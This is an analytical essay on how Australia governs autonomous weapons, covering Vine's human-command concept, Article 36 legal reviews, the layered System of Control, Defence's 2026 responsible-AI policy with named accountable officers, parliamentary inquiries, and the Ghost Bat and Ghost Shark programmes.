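
The aircraft in the concept's example waits for approval, but other passages describe machines that could not wait. The loosest of the four levels of control allows a person to start a machine and then take no further part. Vine concludes that some Australian systems will need to make decisions at machine speed, because some attacks will come too fast for people to weigh their options. He also expects Australia to need machines that can use lethal force, because its adversaries will have them.

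Vine's plan for swarms goes further. At present one operator controls one system. Later, one operator would control a swarm, and eventually an operator would guide a swarm that controls its own actions. Such a swarm would not need constant communication with a central point or among all its members, which makes it hard to jam but may also leave the operator without a dependable way to call it back. Vine also wants defensive swarms that can adapt to the pace of an attacking swarm, a pace at which an operator could do little more than watch.

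All these systems could satisfy the one "must" among the capability principles. For example, a commander could give a defensive swarm a goal, an area and a finishing time, launch it, and turn to other work. The commander would still have exercised command, which in the 2019 concept means only deciding what the swarm is to achieve, but would have left control, meaning how to achieve it, to the swarm.

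On this reading, "human commanded" is a commitment to human responsibility more than to human intervention. Vine's wording supports this. He introduces the split between command and control under the heading "Human Responsible", and in his summary he promises that people will remain responsible for what the machines do and that Defence will show clear lines of accountability. He makes no similar promise that a person will be able to stop a machine.

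Responsibility is also the easier promise to keep, because Australian Defence Force doctrine already makes commanders accountable for whatever happens under their command. Someone will have to answer for a swarm's mistake whatever level of control the commander chose. This accountability gives commanders a strong reason to choose carefully, but no means of correcting a choice that turns out badly.

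Defenders of the concept can reply that setting limits in advance is a form of control. Commanders have long worked this way. Australian Defence Force doctrine describes "control measures", such as boundaries, air defence areas and minefields marked on a map, which regulate what forces do without detailed explanation. It also notes that submarines normally receive orders infrequently. They are still considered to be under control. A commander who confines a swarm to ten square kilometres of sea for twenty minutes has likewise decided much of what it can do.

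Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes a procedure for applying this idea. Before deploying an autonomous system, commanders and experts would write an "advance control directive" that authorises its future actions. This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which people record what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders and experts would first work with the system in development, trials and simulation. A simulator could slow down a fast cyber defence so that people could follow each decision, or speed up an undersea vehicle's long, uneventful patrol so that they stayed alert. Devitt reasons that training can speed up instinctive decisions to a point, but not careful deliberation, so the deliberation has to happen before the fight. Command can then secure responsibility "without necessarily requiring constant direct control".

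The medical comparison is helpful but limited. A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a weapons directive governs what may happen to other people. The machine also applies it without anyone present to interpret it, as a doctor does for a patient. Devitt also holds that people are morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough. If a system is not, its commander may not meet this condition for moral responsibility, even after writing a thorough directive.

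The submarine comparison has a similar weakness. A submarine has a captain, and under Australian Defence Force doctrine, subordinates who are out of contact should depart from a plan that no longer fits the situation, within their commander's intent. The doctrine still describes "set and forget" as a fundamental error and directs commanders to "set, follow, check, support and adapt". A machine may keep following its instructions after the reason for them has gone, so commanders have at least as much reason to follow and check the work of a swarm as that of capable officers.

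Limits set in advance are most convincing when a machine can follow them without interpreting much about its surroundings. A clock can end a mission on time, and satellite navigation can keep a drone inside an area, although Vine suggests misleading enemy machines with false GPS signals, and an enemy could do the same to Australian ones. A rule against attacking civilians is much harder to build in because it depends on how accurately the machine's classifier identifies them. On Vine's aircraft, an operator can correct the classifier and a person must approve the attack. A commander who launches an armed machine without either check has to choose a place and time in which a classification error is unlikely to kill a civilian.

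## Australia's weapons reviews and the chain of controls on the use of force

Before a commander chooses where and when to use an autonomous weapon, other people have bought it, tested it, checked it against the law and trained its operators. These steps involve many of the decisions that determine what the weapon might hit, and Australia has built its diplomatic case on them. In March 2019 it gave a UN expert group a paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The group discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's session report, *UN GGE on LAWS*, Australia submitted the paper alongside one from 2018 on how it reviews new weapons.

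Vine described both papers as an attempt to show that existing humanitarian law can regulate current and foreseeable weapons. Australian officials were therefore arguing for that position as well as describing their procedures.

### The layers of the System of Control

Australia's system for controlling the use of force has nine stages. Sanders, a University of Queensland researcher and former Australian Army legal officer, explains it in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024) using the example of a soldier's rifle. A government approves the purchase, testers check that the rifle performs as expected, and lawyers confirm that its expected use is lawful. The soldier learns how to use it and what its limits are, and commanders restrict when anyone may fire it. An imaginary loitering munition that finds and attacks mobile missile launchers shows roughly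 how the chain would work for an autonomous weapon.

Ministers act first, within the law that binds Australia. They use white papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies to guide the armed forces on what to acquire and the broad settings in which to consider using it. For example, they might decide that the forces need to destroy launchers far beyond the front line, but they cannot know at this point which roads the launchers will use or who else will be on those roads.

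Designers then choose the munition's sensors, the objects it will attack and the limits it cannot exceed. A programmed limit can rule out strikes in conditions where civilian harm could not be adequately weighed against military advantage, for instance by blocking attacks inside any town marked on the munition's map.

Testers check whether the munition does what its designers intended, and Defence's lawyers decide whether it can lawfully enter service. Testing a bullet is fairly simple, because testers can count how often it hits a target at a given distance. With the munition, they must find out how well its software recognises a launcher and whether it can abort a strike when something else enters the blast area. Someone must also decide how many errors are acceptable, which Sanders treats as a policy decision because the test data cannot settle it.

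Instructors teach operators what the munition can and cannot recognise. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) treats this understanding as a legal requirement, because people must be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it.

For a particular operation, senior commanders issue rules of engagement and targeting directives. Sanders expects these orders to need more detail for AI weapons than for other weapons. A directive might allow an AI munition on an open plain at night but forbid it near roads that refugees use.

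The commander in the field then decides whether to launch, over what area and for how long. Nobody necessarily has to approve the strike itself. Sanders reads the Australian paper to mean that a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, given suitable design choices and limits on deployment.

After the operation, staff evaluate what happened and report the findings to those responsible for each earlier stage. If the munition hit a crane lorry, engineers might retrain the software, instructors might warn operators about cranes, and lawyers might narrow the approval. These changes protect people in later attacks but cannot undo the harm to the lorry's driver.

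### What an Article 36 review decides

The legal review is based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. Australia described its practice to the UN expert group in *The Australian Article 36 Review Process* (2018).

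The Australian Department of Defence turned the duty into instructions for its staff in *Legal Services in Defence* (2020), which was in effect until July 2023. Staff had to involve Defence Legal, the department's lawyers, at every formal decision gate in the study, development or acquisition of a weapon. A "new or materially modified" weapon needed a legal review before it entered service. Contractors also had to involve the lawyers if their contracts included that duty, which matters when a company writes the software. Cyber Daily reported that Defence has since renewed its promise to review all weapons and means of warfare. In its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), Defence also tells staff to seek legal advice early.

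Documents released with the 2020 instruction list the legal tests. Reviewers ask whether the weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and whether its effects would be indiscriminate. They consider proportionality, precautions and harm to the natural environment, and check treaties on particular weapons, from an 1868 declaration against small explosive projectiles to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

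A munition with an ordinary explosive charge might pass most of these tests easily, but how it chooses its targets is harder to review. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that reviewers normally presume a weapon's human operator will comply with the law. They do not ask, for example, whether a rifle can tell a soldier from a civilian. This munition's software helps make that distinction, so its reviewers have to assess how well it does so. They therefore depend on test data that the developer may have produced, and few lawyers can judge such data alone. The ICRC's guide to Article 36 reviews calls for rigorous and multidisciplinary review, which for this munition would mean including engineers as well as lawyers.

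The treaty's phrase "in some or all circumstances" determines what a review can impose. A weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances cannot enter service, but one that would be unlawful only in some can, provided it is not used in those. Reviewers might approve the munition for open country but not for towns. They will not be present when it is used, so designers, instructors and commanders have to apply the limit after the review. Sanders wants the system to specify how each later stage will enforce it.

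### An update after approval

Suppose that Defence Legal approved the munition for areas with little civilian traffic. In tests, the software mistook one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher. The enemy then starts covering its launchers with netting, and the munition fails to detect most of them. The manufacturer retrains the software on new pictures. It now finds the netted launchers, but it also mistakes one civilian lorry in 50 for a launcher, because a load under a tarpaulin looks much like a launcher under a net.

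These invented figures show how a modest software change can alter the legal assessment. If the software wrongly matches a lorry with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match among *n* lorries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. On a flight that passes 40 civilian lorries, the update raises that chance from about 18 per cent to about 55 per cent.

The update changes the software that the munition relies on to distinguish a launcher from a civilian lorry. Because the airframe, engine and warhead stay the same, a project manager who thinks of weapons as hardware could install it as routine maintenance. For software, "materially modified" makes sense only if it refers to how a change affects what the weapon might attack. A small edit to the recognition threshold could then need a review even if a complete rewrite of the battery software did not.

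Even with that definition, nobody knows whether an update is material until someone has tested it. The manufacturer may test only the detection of netted launchers, which it set out to improve, and report a success. If nobody reruns the tests with civilian lorries, the lawyers may never learn of a change that needs review.

At the new error rate, passing ten lorries carries about the same risk as passing 40 did before, so in a new review the lawyers could approve the update for emptier areas instead of grounding the munition. Commanders would have to rewrite their targeting directives, and instructors would have to explain the new weakness. Units would also need to know which software version each munition carried, since a directive written for the old version would be too permissive for the new one.

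### Weapons that keep changing

A manufacturer's update happens on a specific date, but a munition that kept learning in service could change without anyone deciding to modify it. Its legal approval, like its test results, might then no longer apply. Sanders and Copeland conclude that such weapons will need ongoing legal review of any changes they make to their own operation, perhaps throughout their service life.

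One remedy is to review the weapon in stages. Defence's decision gates already suit this approach. Lawyers could examine the target categories and training data during design, test results before purchase, and field trial results before service. They would then find problems while engineers could still fix them cheaply. Staged review is less useful for changes after the weapon enters service, unless the reviews continue.

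The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, has studied other regulatory regimes with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Their suggestions include procedures that start ongoing reviews automatically and a further review whenever new evidence of harm appears. A review prompted by harm would be useful for the munition, because a wrongly struck lorry would reopen the approval even if the manufacturer had reported no change. However, somebody has to find and report the harm, which is difficult behind enemy lines.

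Limits on learning would make reviews more manageable. Forces could freeze the software during operations, so that every munition flew with a version the lawyers had approved. Vine's imaginary aircraft has a partial restriction, which limits its learning only when the link to its operator fails. But such limits would slow adaptation. If the enemy changed its netting, a frozen munition would keep missing launchers until Defence had tested and approved the next version.

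Reviewing every significant change is realistic when updates arrive twice a year, but much harder when they arrive weekly. Defence could ask the lawyers to set pass marks in advance, run each update through standard tests, and send the lawyers only the failures and borderline cases. That would save time, but the tests would need updating too, because pictures taken before the netting appeared would not test how the system handles lorries under tarpaulins.

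Governments have not settled the matter either. The UN expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the French delegate listed subjects missing from the report, including legal reviews of modified systems and how far a system may change its own mission parameters. The American delegate said the group had lacked time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

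### Australia's position at the United Nations

Australian diplomats have argued that states should apply existing law. Devitt and Copeland quote Australia's 2019 position that, if states uphold their existing obligations, "there is no need to implement a specific ban" on autonomous weapons "at this time". This argument depends on other governments conducting honest reviews, and "at this time" leaves Australia room to change its mind. In a 2018 statement, published as the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the Australian delegation also called a ban premature and said that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility.

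The System of Control supports this position because it answers the demand that a person be able to intervene in each attack. If limits set in advance are a form of control, Australia can count the decisions of designers, testers and lawyers as well as the commander's. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell after firing it, but few people conclude that the crew has lost control of it. The comparison is only partly fair, because the crew picked the target shortly before firing, whereas the munition may find its own target half an hour after launch, in a place the commander has not seen since. The earlier controls can replace intervention only to the extent that the people who set them foresaw the conditions of the attack.

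Australia's voting supports international action more than its legal argument might suggest. Australia backed a UN resolution on AI weapons in 2024, according to *ADF unveils robotic and autonomous weapons amid calls for stronger ethical guidelines* (Manuel, 2024). Such votes can commit a state to very little. For example, the draft resolution on autonomous weapons before the UN General Assembly in 2025 only noted the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding treaty.

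In May 2025, the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025) welcomed the expert group's progress on behalf of Australia and 20 other states, including Britain, France and Japan. That November, in a working paper for the convention's annual meeting, Australia (2025) called the convention "equipped to address new weapons technologies" and promised to do its utmost for the group's success. It also condemned the obstruction that had cut the meeting to one day. Australia neither asked for a binding treaty there nor repeated its 2019 argument against a ban. This may be a softer tone more than a new position. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a campaigners' primer from April 2025, still described Australia as holding that no new law was required.

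The report that the expert group adopted in 2026 suits the Australian approach quite well. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the September meeting that it requires control and human judgement and includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". The report is not binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November the convention's members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force open.

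### The critics and the government's reply

Critics doubt that national reviews can be relied on so heavily. Each government judges weapons that it wants to use and may already have spent heavily on, and Article 36 of the Protocol does not oblige it to publish the result. When the group Article 36 (2016) briefed delegates to the UN talks, only six states had given even a short outline of their review procedures there. Two countries could examine the same munition, accept different error rates and reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders might never learn why. The duty to review weapons also does not bind states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, although they may conduct reviews under their own policies. The group has suggested making some results public and involving independent bodies in enforcement.

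Some of the doubts come from inside Australia. In 2015 a Senate committee was "not convinced" that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only rules for autonomous weapons, and recommended that the government support international efforts to regulate them. *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, from the campaign group SafeGround, called for a treaty to prohibit weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control and weapons that target human beings. An article published by Transcend (2026) describes the government as apparently unwilling to place any limits on autonomous weapons. That is too strong, since a legal review can restrict a weapon or keep it out of service. But the government sets those limits itself and can relax them without other countries' agreement.

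Sanders thinks the System of Control is useful but acknowledges its weaknesses. It largely redescribes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, which makes it easy to follow but also easy to adopt without doing anything new. Spreading control over many stages can also spread responsibility. If the munition hits a civilian lorry, the testers can say they reported the error rate, the lawyers can say they restricted the area, and the commander can say the weapon had legal approval. Sanders therefore wants each person's responsibilities written down, so that nobody assumes legal compliance is someone else's job. In 2024 Sanders also wrote that Australia still had to decide which legal judgements a machine could make and set the standards it must meet.

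The government has responded to the complaint about uneven reviews mainly by sharing its methods. Besides describing its process to the UN, the Australian Defence Force convened experts from eight states in Sydney in April 2024 to discuss how to review autonomous weapons. It was the second such meeting in two years, according to *Weapons* (2024), a summary of the experts' report on the legal blog barnoldlaw. Such meetings may improve reviews in the countries that attend, but they do not let outsiders check whether a particular review was sound, and they have the least influence on governments that do not want to review their weapons carefully.

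Critics also object that people in the early layers cannot judge a particular attack. A lawyer who approves the munition in Canberra has no idea who will be on a certain road two years later. Australia's answer is that the commander judges the attack in a later layer, at launch, under current orders and with current intelligence, and that the design can rule out strikes nobody could assess properly. This is persuasive for a ten-minute search of an empty plain, but much less so for a half-hour search along a road. If refugees reach the road in the twentieth minute, the commander's judgement is out of date, and the refugees are safe only if the software recognises them or somebody can still call off the attack.

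## Named accountability in Australia's 2026 AI policy and its drone programmes

Sanders warned that when control of a weapon is spread over many stages, everyone involved can blame someone else for a mistake. In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence published policy settings for the responsible use of AI that address this problem. At each stage of an AI system's life, one identifiable official, the accountable officer, must answer for what the system does.

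### Scope and obligations

The policy applies to the Department of Defence, the Australian Defence Force and the Australian Submarine Agency. It covers AI from research to decommissioning, in offices as well as in combat, and includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It fills a gap left by the government's 2024 AI policy, which excluded defence and the intelligence agencies (*Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, The Conversation, 2026).

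The Australian Signals Directorate, which collects foreign signals intelligence, is exempt from the policy because it has its own ethical framework for AI. If the directorate's AI identified a ship from its radio traffic and a Navy drone then followed that ship, the identification would fall under the directorate's framework and the use of the drone under the policy.

Defence also uses an international definition of AI, under which a system "infers" from its inputs how to produce outputs. A machine that only follows fixed rules arguably does not do this, so the policy may not cover mines and the simplest air defence modes, which Vine's concept includes. These weapons still need a legal review.

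Defence requires its use of AI to be lawful, follow five principles, and have controls in proportion to the risk. A hypothetical listening device for an uncrewed undersea vehicle illustrates what the principles require in practice. The device's software classifies passing vessels by the sound of their engines.

| Principle | What Defence requires | Applied to the listening device |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable | Staff use informed judgement and care, and every outcome is attributable to an identifiable official | Someone answers if the software reports a ferry as a warship |
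| Bias and harm mitigation | The design lets people detect, correct and reduce bias and harm that they could reasonably anticipate | Engineers check how it handles fishing boats that were rare in its training data |
| Explainable | People can trace how inputs relate to outputs, and can interact with the system meaningfully | An analyst can find the recording behind a classification |
| Human-centric | Staff consider the planned, likely and potential effects on people | Planners consider the crews it tracks as well as the analysts who rely on it |
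| Reliable and secure | It performs reliably in well-defined uses, resists interference and has provisions for failure | Testers try it in busy shipping lanes and play it fake engine noise |

The controls include testing, training, reporting and reviews after an incident. Light controls might be enough if the device only counted ships, but Defence would need much stronger ones if its classifications could lead to a torpedo attack. However, the policy has no risk scale and does not specify which controls go with which level of risk, so two officials could apply quite different controls to the same device.

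### One device, several accountable officers

The policy gives design authorities, capability sponsors and capability managers as examples of who could be accountable officers. It does not assign them to particular stages, but for the listening device, a design authority might be accountable during development, a capability sponsor during its purchase, and a capability manager, such as the head of the Navy, once it entered service.

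Before each handover, the outgoing officer must document and accept the device's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the successor. The explanation must cover how people are to control the device and the limits of that method. For example, the design authority might record that the software confuses two kinds of diesel engine in shallow water, that nobody has tested it in heavy rain, and that an analyst should confirm each classification before a commander acts on it. Defence must also document the transfer of accountability.

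These records make it harder for the new officer to plead ignorance and help an investigator find out who knew about a weakness. Earlier officers remain accountable for their own decisions, so a design authority who left out the diesel problem would still have to answer for the omission years later.

Delegation, unlike a handover, leaves accountability for the device with the capability manager, because the device is still at the same stage of its life. The manager cannot operate every vehicle, so authority passes down the chain of command to a commander and then to an operator. If accountability passed down too, a senior official could escape blame by delegating to someone junior, and the operator could end up answering for a design that others had approved. Each delegation must also be documented.

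If an operator misreads the screen and reports a ferry as a warship, the operator is accountable for the misreading and the capability manager is accountable for the outcome, including whether the operator had enough training. Defence does not say what accountability involves. The policy sets no penalties or standard of fault, so a manager could be accountable for a mistake that no reasonable person would have prevented. Any punishment would depend on other rules, such as military discipline or criminal law.

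The handover rules apply only when the accountable officer changes, so they would miss software changes made while the same officer is in charge. If the manufacturer retrained the device during its third year in service, the rules would not require anyone to record its new weaknesses. Defence requires "ongoing assurance", which should catch some of these changes, but it sets no trigger for a new record. The Cove article on the ninety-second strike decision proposes a similar trigger for legal reviews, which Defence would repeat whenever the model behind a targeting tool is updated, retrained or replaced.

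### Control models and the commander's choice

A control model describes how people interact with an AI system, how they control it throughout its operations, and how it interacts with other machines. The accountable officer must ensure that the model suits the system and that users have training that matches the risk. The policy's examples include a human in or on the loop, human-machine teaming and machine-machine teaming. They do not include Vine's loosest setting, in which a human only starts the loop, but the open-ended list does not rule it out.

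Machine-machine teaming is the hardest of these to supervise. The listening device might detect a ship and send the ship's position to a drone boat, which changes course to investigate. No person takes part in the exchange. Under the policy's definition, the control model would still have to describe how people control the two machines, perhaps by limiting the area the boat may enter and being able to recall it.

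Mistakes can also arise when one machine passes information to the other. The boat might treat a doubtful classification as fact, even if both machines had performed well when tested alone. Each machine could have its own accountable officer, and the policy does not settle which officer would answer for such an error.

The 2026 policy appears to move the choice of how much human control to require away from the battlefield. In Vine's 2020 concept, the operational commander sets the level of control. Under the policy, the accountable officer must ensure a suitable control model, and none of the three posts given as examples of that role is an operational command.

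The two rules are compatible if the accountable officer approves a range of settings and the commander chooses within it. The capability manager might require an analyst to confirm the device's reports near shipping lanes, but allow it to report directly to other machines in waters closed to civilians. The commander would then choose the setting for each patrol. Vine expected something like this, since he recognised that commanders can choose only from the settings that designers provide.

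This arrangement is less clear in an emergency. A commander under attack might want the device to report directly to other machines near a shipping lane, a setting the manager has not approved. Vine would leave the decision to the commander, who knows the situation best. Under the policy, someone would have to accept and document the risk of that setting. The policy should probably prevail, because it sets current obligations, while the concept only proposes how to design a future force. A better solution would be to specify in the control model, in advance, what a commander may change without asking.

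Accountability also overlaps, because commanders already answer for everything that happens under their command. If the device contributed to a wrongful attack, both the commander and the capability manager would be accountable. This can be reasonable, just as a captain and an engineer may both answer for a collision caused by faulty steering. But it could lead to arguments about who is answerable, and avoiding those is part of the appeal of having a single accountable officer.

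### What Parliament heard

The policy followed two inquiries by a defence subcommittee of the Australian Parliament. Parliament announced the end of the earlier inquiry in November 2024 (Parliament of Australia, 2024). That inquiry's chapter on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, records a sharp disagreement about whether existing law is enough.

The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a ban on lethal technology that cannot work with an "informed human in the loop", meaning someone who scrutinises the machine's output and knows how easily people over-trust it. It also warned of a "responsibility vacuum" if no individual could be held to account for what an autonomous weapon did.

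Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, thought the existing rules were adequate in principle, though some might need to be reinterpreted. He conceded that criminal liability usually requires a person who acted with intent and knowledge, and that there may be no such person when a system acts with some autonomy. In that case, he said, the state that chose to use the system is responsible.

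The subcommittee agreed with Liivoja and looked to state responsibility to address the accountability vacuum. Defence's later policy goes further than the subcommittee thought necessary by also making an individual answerable. It still does not fill the gap in criminal law that Liivoja described, because a capability manager who neither intended nor foresaw an unlawful attack lacks a guilty mind, even if named as accountable.

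Other witnesses were more worried about how the machines would work in practice. RAND Australia, a research organisation, said experienced people may trust a mature system over their own judgement. Sanders told the inquiry that when several AI tools feed into one targeting decision, each needs independent assurance. The Law and the Future of War Research Group called Defence's AI policy "confused and convoluted" and asked for more openness about who was responsible for it.

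Defence replied that it was developing a responsible AI policy, drawing on the government's ethics framework and on British and American policies. It also cited its legal reviews and its layered System of Control, and promised not to deploy a weapon it could not use lawfully. The subcommittee made no formal recommendation on AI, but said Defence would need ways to test such systems before they entered service, designs that reduce over-trust, and training in what the systems cannot do.

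The later report, Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2023–24* (2026), appeared in January. Its chapter on drones, *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, is mostly about what to buy. Several witnesses thought Defence was spending too much on a few sophisticated machines and too little on cheap, expendable ones. On control, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, called for a dedicated defence policy on autonomous systems and AI. Mick Ryan, a retired major general, said armies already know how to build trust and confirm accountability among people, and now have to adapt that knowledge to machines.

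The committee acknowledged that it had received "limited evidence" on how Defence ensures compliance with international policy, but said it was satisfied that the armed forces were complying. That evidence seems too thin to justify such confidence. In its nineteenth recommendation, the committee asked the government to ensure that the regulations on Defence's use of autonomous systems are "fit for purpose" and have due regard for humanitarian law. It did not name a regulation that fell short or propose a test for fitness.

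Defence published its AI policy two months later. The document has a 2025 copyright date, so officials had probably written much of it before the committee reported. The policy partly meets ASPI's request because it covers AI in every kind of machine, but its only separate provision for autonomous weapons is a reminder about legal review.

### What critics say is missing

The Conversation described the policy as closer to a statement of intent than a plan. The policy does not set out how the Army, Navy and Air Force should put its requirements into practice. It makes testing a main control but does not explain how to test AI that may behave unpredictably in combat. It also includes little on monitoring, resources or reporting. Britain has gone further by appointing responsible AI officers across its defence ministry and publishing a progress report.

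Defence made its Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance. It also lists outside bodies that can examine its work, including parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for the intelligence agencies, an inspector-general. These bodies can expose a failure, but most would do so after the event. None has to approve a control model before an AI system enters service.

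In a 2026 podcast summarised in Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms*, Paul Robards, Defence's chief data integration officer, and Andrew Seedhouse, another senior official, said that officers remain personally accountable for all decisions. They also said that experimental systems run on test ranges with physical limits, and that office software stays in an isolated environment until it passes vetting. This account does not specify what counts as a pass. The officials presented AI mainly as a tool that ranks options and shows commanders the source data behind them. That description fits headquarters software better than an armed vehicle that acts out of contact.

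Another complaint is that spending has outpaced the rules. The 2026 National Defence Strategy commits about A$425 billion to military capability by 2035–36 and treats AI as a force multiplier, according to The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026). The article proposes audits of high-stakes decisions, points at which AI-assisted decisions must slow down for human review, and a clear position on what Australia will not let AI decide. It wrongly places the legal requirement for human judgement in targeting under Article 36, which concerns weapons reviews, but its proposals do not depend on this error.

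Turillazzi's policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, calls for a "slow mode" that requires stronger evidence in a crisis and makes the software display its uncertainty. Each important output would also carry a record of the model version and assumptions behind it. Australia's 2026 AI policy lacks specific requirements like these, but an accountable officer could write them into a control model without waiting for new rules.

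The strategy seems to offer such officers little help. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) takes six research priorities from it, including autonomous systems, AI and undersea warfare. All six are technologies, and none is a method of keeping them under human control. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* finds little guidance in the strategy on how to develop such machines quickly without raising the risk of escalation.

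The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) argues that the policy could keep useful machines out of service. The author's company works on electronic warfare systems that detect and jam the signals controlling enemy drones, and that learn from each encounter. The article argues that such a system could never meet the explainability principle, because nobody can trace an input through the billions of numbers in a large model. Officials who are personally accountable for a machine they cannot predict will sensibly refuse to field it.

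The author has a commercial interest but makes a good point about incentives. An official may face blame for approving a jammer that disrupts a hospital's communications, but much less blame for leaving soldiers without one. The article suggests judging officials on how well they tested and supervised a system, as the law judges soldiers on whether they acted reasonably. The policy already partly takes this approach by limiting the duty to mitigate harm to what people could "reasonably" anticipate.

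Whether a learning jammer can meet the traceability principle depends on what "traceable" means. Few modern systems could comply if it requires an explanation of every calculation inside the model, but a learning jammer probably could if it requires only a record of the inputs, the model version and the outputs. Robards and Seedhouse seem to have meant the looser sense when they spoke of tracing options back to source data. Defence could settle this by defining the term. It currently allows controls to vary with risk but applies the traceability principle to a jammer and a missile in the same terms.

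### The Ghost Bat

The MQ-28A Ghost Bat is an uncrewed combat aircraft that Boeing Australia developed with the Royal Australian Air Force to fly alongside crewed aircraft. In December 2025 the government announced another A$1.4 billion for a first operational fleet.

Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the Air Force's head of capability, gave the clearest public assurance about control of the drone in November 2025. He told the parliamentary inquiry that it can "move autonomously under control" and that "we always have a person in control of it", either at a ground station or in another aircraft. The drone had flown more than 100 times by then.

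Hogan called the aircraft "semi-autonomous". In the American directive, that term describes a weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected. Hogan was describing how the aircraft moves, so his use of the term does not establish that an operator would select its targets. A person "in control" could be in the loop, approving each shot, or only on the loop.

The difference became more important when the Ghost Bat began to fire weapons. Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* reports that it shot down a fighter-class target drone with a missile in a trial in late 2025. The trial was easy in one respect, because the only aircraft in danger was the target drone. In battle, someone would have to be sure that the target was not an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and would need time to call off the shot.

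That person may also have to watch several aircraft. *Aligning for advantage* (Davis 2025) reports that one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, controlled two Ghost Bats during the capability demonstrations that ended in July 2025. The Air Force planned to control a Ghost Bat from a fighter in 2026. A fighter pilot has to fly and survive as well as supervise, so an approval step that works aboard a radar aircraft may not work as well in a fighter. Under the policy, the accountable officer should ask whether each arrangement needs its own control model.

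The accountable officer will also have to keep up with changes to the software. Mel Hupfield, then chief of the Air Force, said in 2021 that the aircraft's "true value" lay in the code and algorithms behind its behaviour. Davis wants such systems updated within hours. The officer could not accept and document the risks of every version at that pace unless testing were largely automated.

The policy does not require Defence to publish the name of an accountable officer or the details of a control model. Defence has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy could exploit knowing exactly when the Ghost Bat needs permission to fire. But it could say whether a person must approve each attack, and what the aircraft does if it loses contact, without revealing much about how to defeat it.

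### The Ghost Shark

Less is public about control of the Ghost Shark, a long-range undersea vehicle that Anduril Australia developed with the Royal Australian Navy. After the company delivered three prototypes, the government announced in September 2025 that it would spend A$1.7 billion on a fleet to gather intelligence and strike targets. The parliamentary report gives the vehicle's missions and cost but, unlike in its account of the Ghost Bat, includes no evidence on who controls it or how.

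Hogan's assurance would be hard to repeat for the Ghost Shark. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so a submerged vehicle cannot rely on constant contact with an operator. Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales, told Powell that keeping a human in the loop needs a reliable link, and that forces with such a link "might just as well use a remotely piloted system". The second claim is too sweeping, because a machine that navigates for itself can free its operator to concentrate on the attack. But the need for a reliable link is a serious problem for a vehicle whose main advantage is that it can stay hidden far from home.

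Davis writes that Australia's approach to trusted autonomy always keeps humans "on the loop". A person could supervise an underwater vehicle that closely only if it came near the surface to communicate or relayed messages through something else, such as a drone boat. Either method could give away its position. The Navy could also set limits before departure that let the Ghost Shark spend weeks collecting intelligence on its own but require it to make contact for fresh approval before any attack. The policy permits this arrangement and looser ones.

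An unarmed patrol can be dangerous too. The Strategist's article on AI governance warns that Chinese commanders might be unable to tell whether Australian undersea vehicles are looking for ordinary warships or tracking submarines that carry nuclear missiles. If they feared that the vehicles were tracking those submarines, they might escalate. A control model that focuses on the moment of attack would not address this risk, because the harm could come from where the vehicle goes and how long it follows another vessel.

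### A payload for three navies

On 30 May 2026 the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced a shared project to develop AI-enabled payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles. A payload is the equipment that does a vehicle's main job, such as sensing or striking. The work is the first signature project of Pillar II of AUKUS, the advanced-technology part of the three countries' security partnership. Deliveries should begin in 2027.

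The Australian Institute of International Affairs article says that the project will strengthen undersea awareness and strike options. The article does not describe an agreed standard of human control. It recommends that the partners specify when autonomous systems may operate without direct human oversight, and that the Australian Defence Force write doctrine identifying the points at which a person must intervene.

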